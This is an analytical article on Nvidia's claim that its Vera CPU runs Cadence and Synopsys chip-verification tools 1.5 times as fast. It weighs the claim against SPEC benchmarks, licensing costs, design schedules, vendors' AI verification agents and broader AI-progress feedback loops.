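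Nvidia describes these results as coming from its own initial testing, although *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Slashes Chip Verification Times at Cadence and Synopsys* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives the impression that the two software companies got them in their own operations. At 1.5 times the speed, a run takes a third less time. The article's headline describes this as cutting times "by 1.5x", which is impossible because a cut of 1× would already reduce them to zero.

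Designing chips on Arm servers is not new. Arm said in 2020 that it would move most of its design computing to Amazon's cloud, including servers with Amazon's Arm-based Graviton2 chips. In March 2026, Synopsys listed VCS among its programs for Arm machines, along with tools for synthesis, timing, power and manufacturing checks. Synopsys promises a low total cost of computing in the announcement but gives no speeds to compare with Vera's.

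Nvidia's advance over this earlier work is therefore a faster Arm chip, not the move to Arm. Customers can't recompile VCS or Jasper themselves, so they depend on Synopsys and Cadence to adapt the programs to Olympus. Nvidia is working with both companies on this but doesn't say whether the tested versions already included such changes, so the 1.5× gain may come partly from software changes.

### A baseline without a name

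Mujtaba's article includes Nvidia's chart, which labels the slower machine "NVIDIA Production Solution". This presumably means the servers Nvidia's engineers were already using. Those servers could have Grace chips, current x86 chips or x86 chips that are several years old.

The number of cores in those chips makes a great difference. If each Vera core did 1.5 times the work of an older core with both processors full, the gain per processor would be

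1.5 × 88 ÷ cores in the older processor

| Cores in the older processor | Vera's gain per processor |
|---|---|
| 64 | 2.06× |
| 72, as in Grace | 1.83× |
| 128 | 1.03× |
| 192 | 0.69× |

Vera would finish each test sooner than a 128-core chip but complete only 3% more tests per processor. It would complete 31% fewer than a 192-core chip. If the baseline was Grace, the 1.5× figure would match Nvidia's claim that Vera has 1.5 times Grace's IPC, but it would not show how Vera compares with x86.

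The 1.5× figure may not be a per-core speedup for Jasper. Nvidia's post mentions equal core counts only for VCS, although Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA deploys Vera CPU to speed chip design tools*, applies that condition to both programs. Jasper can use additional cores to check more properties at once. If Nvidia compared 88 Vera cores with 64 older ones, the extra cores alone could make Jasper up to 1.38 times as fast, and each Vera core might be only 9% faster.

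The VCS comparison is also unclear, even with equal core counts, because Nvidia doesn't say whether the other cores were busy. If the old servers had x86 chips, running all the cores at once would favor Vera.

Mitchell notes that Nvidia did not disclose the full range of workloads. Without an average, readers can't tell what a typical test would gain. If five tests took equally long on the old machine, and Vera ran one of them 1.5 times as fast and the other four 1.1 times as fast, the whole set would finish 1.16 times as fast.

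The number of runs matters most for formal verification. A solver that happens to make a good guess early can finish in minutes instead of hours, and a small change in timing or step order can make it search differently. The times for a single pair of Jasper runs could therefore differ by 1.5× through luck. Nvidia doesn't say how many times it ran either program.

### Related programs in SPEC CPU 2026

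SPEC's integer suite provides some evidence of how Vera compares with a named rival. It includes the circuit-design programs abc and vpr, and gem5, the processor simulator that Phoronix compiled in May.

Of the three programs, abc is the closest to Jasper, since SPEC lists formal verification among abc's functions. Like VCS, gem5 simulates events in a model of a machine, but its model is much less detailed than RTL.

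The Nvidia figures for Vera that Tom's Hardware lists come from a two-chip server. SPEC (2026) published Dell's result for two EPYC 9755s and Supermicro's result for a single EPYC 9575F.

| Server | Cores | abc | vpr | gem5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Vera chips | 176 | 823 | 815 | 1,300 |
| Two EPYC 9755s | 256 | 806 | 912 | 1,270 |
| One EPYC 9575F | 64 | 260 | 269 | 370 |
| **Vera's lead per core** | | | | |
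| Over the 9755 | | 1.49× | 1.30× | 1.49× |
| Over the 9575F | | 1.15× | 1.10× | 1.28× |

Vera is almost exactly 1.5 times as fast per core as the 9755 on abc and gem5, so Nvidia's claim for Jasper and VCS is believable if its old servers had similar chips. But the whole Vera server is only 2% faster than the 9755 server on those two programs, close to the 3% in the hypothetical case, and it is 11% slower on vpr. Vera is less than 1.3 times as fast per core as the 9575F on all the programs tested.

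These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Vera because both AMD results used AMD's own compiler, while Nvidia used GCC. Another published run of two 9755s, which SPEC lists with energy measurements, scored 896 in total, almost the same as Nvidia's figure for that chip. Vera's per-core leads over that run are larger, at 1.71 times on abc, 1.55 on vpr and 1.77 on gem5.

A Vera server would probably use less energy than the AMD server when running abc, though this is a rough estimate and Nvidia hasn't published a measurement. In the energy run, the AMD server drew about 1,240 watts on average. Vera's score is 1.17 times as high, so a Vera server would use less energy per job if it drew less than about 1,450 watts. Two Vera chips at their highest power setting, with full memory, should need less than 1,000 watts, which leaves over 450 for fans, drives and losses.

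None of these programs can replace timing VCS and Jasper on a real design. SPEC has to keep its tests small enough to run hundreds of copies on one server, while simulating a whole GPU can take far more memory than each copy uses.

### Do software licenses favor faster cores?

Vendors of chip-design software commonly charge by the number of jobs a customer can run at once. Under such a contract, speed per core can matter more than the total work a processor can do.

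Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company's tests keep 150 licenses busy and each license costs $5,000 a year. With cores 1.5 times as fast, 100 licenses would do the same work, saving $250,000 a year. The saving would be the same even if the new processors were no faster than the old ones with all their cores combined. A chip with many slower cores could therefore cost less to buy but more overall, because it would need more licenses.

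Licenses also reduce the value of Vera's second threads. If running a second thread on each core increased simulation work by 11%, the average gain in the Bristol researchers' scientific programs, the company would pay for two licenses per core instead of one to get 11% more work. It would do better to run one test per core. SPEC's per-core scores would then be a poor guide to which chip to buy, because they come from running two copies on each core.

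The argument doesn't necessarily favor Vera over x86. SPEC's list of results includes AMD's EPYC 9375F, which scored 200 with 32 cores, or 6.25 per core. That is 19% more than Vera's 5.26. AMD's compiler may account for most of the difference, since Dell's result for the EPYC 9755 was 18% higher than Nvidia's result for the same chip with GCC. The two cores may therefore be about equally fast, but a company would need almost three of AMD's chips to get as many cores as one Vera provides.

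Nvidia's contracts with Cadence and Synopsys are private, and a customer of its size may well have negotiated terms that don't count every run. In that case, regression testing would depend mainly on total throughput. Thousands of independent tests gain little from Vera's fast communication between cores, and Nvidia's Ian Buck told Tom's Hardware that putting consistent latency ahead of core density "will come at the cost of the legacy workload". Vera's clearest advantage would then be in runs that engineers wait for, such as a test of a bug fix or a proof that takes all night.

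## Will faster verification bring new chips sooner?

NVIDIA describes its use of Vera to design later chips as a "continuous feedback loop" in which each generation helps to build the next. This loop exists but is weak. If CPU-bound checks take up 30% of a chip's design time, running them 1.5 times as fast shortens the design time by 10%, or about ten weeks in a two-year project. Engineers could instead use the time saved to run extra tests, which might reduce the number of faults in the chip but would not bring it out sooner.

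### Half of a project goes to verification

The usual figures for verification time come from a survey that Siemens, which sells chip-design software, runs with Wilson Research Group every two years. In the 2026 edition, functional verification took an average of 49% of chip projects' time, according to Siemens Verification Academy, the company's training site. Nvidia's share may well be higher. Siemens' *Part 8*, an article on the 2022 survey, notes that projects with a lot of new circuitry tend to spend more time on verification, and that processor teams can have five verification engineers for every designer.

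Only 5% of the participants working on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning the first version from the factory was good enough to go into production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%. The other projects needed at least one respin, a corrected version that goes through the factory again.

The 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited people in the same way, so they are easier to compare with each other than with earlier ones. But Siemens Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 320 of its 604 participants worked on chips of this kind, so the 5% who reported success were about 16 people if everyone answered. Siemens also benefits commercially from evidence that verification is getting harder.

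More simulation would prevent only some respins. Harry Foster, who leads the study, argues in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* that no single cause, such as too little automation, explains the decline. Logic errors are still a major cause of respins, but participants also blamed firmware, security, power and timing. Siemens Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* adds that a finished product can fail even when every block passes its tests and proofs, because the parts interact in ways that nobody checked.

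### Engineers' time and machine time

The 49% includes a lot of work that a faster CPU doesn't speed up, such as planning tests and working out why one failed. Verification engineers spend 47% of their time debugging, according to the software company Sigasi, which cites the 2024 survey. *The State of FPGA Functional Verification* (Payne, 2023) reports that on projects using FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip, verification engineers spent 19% of their time in 2022 writing tests and running simulations.

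Multiplying 19% by 49% gives a very rough estimate that simulation takes about 9% of a project's time. FPGA teams can also try a design on the real chip much earlier than Nvidia can.

Engineers' hours are also a poor measure of machine time. A proof that runs overnight takes up no working hours but can delay the whole project if the next step depends on it, while a thousand routine tests run over a weekend may not delay it at all. The finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. Nvidia hasn't said how much of its critical path is spent waiting for CPUs.

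Faster runs also help a little with debugging. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to find and fix a fault, then reruns a test that takes an hour. At 1.5 times the speed, the test takes 40 minutes, and the whole cycle gets 11% shorter.

### The schedule at 1.5×

If CPU-bound runs take up a fraction *f* of the critical path, speeding them up by 1.5 times shortens it by

*f* × (1 − 1/1.5) = *f*/3

The table applies this to an invented project with 24 months of design before tapeout and 12 months from tapeout to launch.

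| CPU-bound share of design time | Design time saved | Months saved | Saving over all 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.8 | 2% |
| 30% | 10% | 2.4 | 7% |
| 50% | 17% | 4.0 | 11% |

These savings are upper limits for each share, because Nvidia reported 1.5× as the best result on selected workloads. If the average gain were 1.2×, the 30% case would save only 5% of the design time.

Faster CPUs do little for the 12 months after tapeout. For an advanced processor, rough durations are:

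- **Manufacturing:** three to five months, because each wafer goes through many hundreds of steps in sequence.
- **Packaging and factory testing:** one to two months.
- **Testing the returned chips:** six months or more, during which engineers run real software at different temperatures and voltages and look for faults that simulation missed.

Manufacturing is also becoming more complicated. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Next-Gen Rosa CPU May Adopt TSMC A16 with Back-Side Power Delivery* (2026) cites industry sources who say the newest 2-nanometer processes have more than twice as many polishing steps as 7-nanometer processes.

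### More tests instead of an earlier date

Nvidia also says the gain could allow more validation in the same time. This could help catch rare bugs. If a bug shows up on average once in a million random tests, the chance of missing it is 37% (*e*⁻¹) after a million tests and 22% (*e*^(−1.5)) after 1.5 million.

If a chip has ten such bugs, the extra tests reduce the expected number missed from 3.7 to 2.2. The chance of catching all ten rises from 1% to 8%, so the first silicon would very probably still contain at least one of them.

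A respin repeats at least part of the manufacturing and packaging, which might add five months. The extra tests would have to prevent about one respin for every two projects to save as much time on average as the 2.4 months in the 30% case. Preventing a respin also saves the cost of making the chip again, and a bug that reaches customers can cost far more, so a company could reasonably choose the tests even if they save less time.

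To run 50% more tests, Nvidia needs 50% more total throughput. A 1.5× gain per core would fall short of that if the old processors had more cores than Vera.

Long runs of real software would still need emulators or prototypes. At 1,000 cycles a second, a CPU simulator would take 32 years to run a trillion cycles, and one 1.5 times as fast would take 21. Siemens (2026) announced in April that it and Nvidia had captured trillions of cycles of a design within days on Siemens's FPGA-based prototyping system.

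### Rosa and the next turn of the loop

Rosa, the CPU that follows Vera, will use a new core called Rigel. Nvidia says Rigel will be faster than Olympus in the same silicon area, with better instruction delivery, a larger L2 cache and more efficient memory handling. Nvidia hasn't given a core count or a figure for the speedup. TrendForce reports that the Chinese outlet ICSmart estimates at least 128 cores and possibly more than 50% higher IPC.

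GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO reveals AI chips and Feynman platform for 2028* reported that Rosa belongs to the Feynman platform, which Nvidia plans for 2028. If the steps after tapeout take about a year, Nvidia has to finish Rosa's design in 2027. It was still deploying Vera for chip design in July 2026, so Vera can help with only the last part of the work on Rosa. If Rosa is ready early, it might also have to wait for the Feynman GPU, unless the GPU's design is finished early too.

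Each new CPU generation saves less design time than the one before. Suppose a chip takes 100 weeks to design, 30 of them limited by CPU speed, and each new CPU is 1.5 times as fast as the last. The first new CPU saves 10 weeks, the second saves 6.7 and the third saves 4.4. Faster CPUs can't save more than 30 weeks in total.

This assumes that later chips are no harder to check. If each generation needs 1.5 times as much simulation as the last, the faster CPU only keeps the schedule from getting longer. That would still help Nvidia, but new chips would not arrive at an increasing pace.

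Nvidia may gain more from what its engineers learn by running VCS and Jasper on Vera. They can measure exactly where the CPU slows down, and Nvidia can use those measurements when designing its next core. Rigel's larger cache and better instruction delivery should suit simulators, but Nvidia hasn't said that its experience with these tools influenced Rigel.

### AI agents that write tests and find bugs

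AI agents could shorten the human part of verification, which faster CPUs barely affect. The three main vendors of chip-design software all announced such agents at the Design Automation Conference in July 2026, using Nvidia's AI software. Cadence described its agents in *The Autonomous Chip-to-System Engineer Has Arrived* (2026), Synopsys in two announcements, one with Nvidia (Synopsys, 2026) and one with AMD and Microsoft (Synopsys, 2026), and Siemens in *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026).

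| Vendor | Task | Claimed gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Validating RTL | More than 40× faster | Five weeks of traditional work |
| Synopsys | Reaching validated RTL | Up to 50× faster, with 20% more coverage | "Traditional" workflows without its agents |
| Synopsys | Debugging | 25–40% less time | Not stated |
| Siemens | Measuring the timing and power of standard circuit cells | More than 10× faster | A process that took weeks |

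None of the vendors names the chip designs behind these figures. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) says that audited baselines and named customers for Synopsys's 50× claim are still to come. Siemens's example isn't functional verification. In September, Synopsys announced Autopilot, a platform of seven specialized agents. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reported that the company planned general availability by the end of the year.

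Amdahl's law limits the gain from even the largest claimed speedups. If verification takes 49% of a project and agents make all of it 40 times as fast, the project finishes 1.9 times as fast. The debugging claim is more modest and easier to believe. Verification engineers spend 47% of their time debugging, so cutting that by 25–40% would free 12–19% of their working hours.

Academic papers disclose more of their test conditions. *AgentDV* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write tests, runs them in a simulator and improves them based on the results. On OpenTitan, an open-source chip design, the tests executed 71.6% of the lines of the design's code and 79.2% of its branches, with most of the gaps in encryption circuits. These tests were written with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models have since been released.

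High coverage doesn't guarantee a correct design. Vedantam (2026), in *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, used an agent to raise coverage on three small designs from between 67% and 92% to 100%. But coverage shows only that a test reached a situation, not that the circuit handled it properly. In the arbiter example, a test can have A and B send requests at once and still miss the double grant if nothing checks the result. Vedantam's separate checker, which was not yet connected to the agent's tests, found a bug in test code Vedantam had written.

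Agents therefore still need conventional tools to check whether a design works. Downing (2026) makes this point about all three vendors' products in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) concludes that progress depends more on how well developers connect models to the verification process than on making the models larger.

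In Siemens Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants reported using AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% said it was broadly integrated into their verification work. The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimization methods, so the 82.8% figure doesn't show how many use agents.

Agents could make fast CPUs more valuable. Cadence's agent, for example, runs hundreds of simulations at once. If CPU-bound runs take 30 weeks of a 100-week design and agents halve the other 70 weeks, the runs would make up 46% of the new 65-week schedule. A CPU 1.5 times as fast would then shorten the schedule by 15%, compared with 10% without agents.

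### Feedback loops in AI progress

Analysts of AI progress use "feedback loop" for a much larger process, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. In 2025 the research organization Forethought described three ways this could happen: AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. Nvidia's use of Vera is a small part of the second, and design agents are a larger part.

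80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how revenue could drive the third. If a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run could do a knowledge worker's job, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Companies would spend the revenue on more chips, which would do more work and provide more computing power for training better AI. This process depends on AI being able to replace such workers, and a faster verification CPU makes little difference to it.

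Hardware loops have much longer delays than software loops. A better training method can run on existing chips, but a better chip design has to be manufactured first, and making many more chips may require new factories that take years to build. If AI companies improved their software every month and Nvidia released a new CPU every two years, the software loop would repeat 60 times in five years and the hardware loop two or three times.

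AI could speed up the hardware loop by shortening the design phase. If agents and faster CPUs together halved the 24 months of design in the earlier example, a new chip would take 24 months instead of 36. Half of that time would come after tapeout, so further gains would depend increasingly on faster manufacturing and testing.
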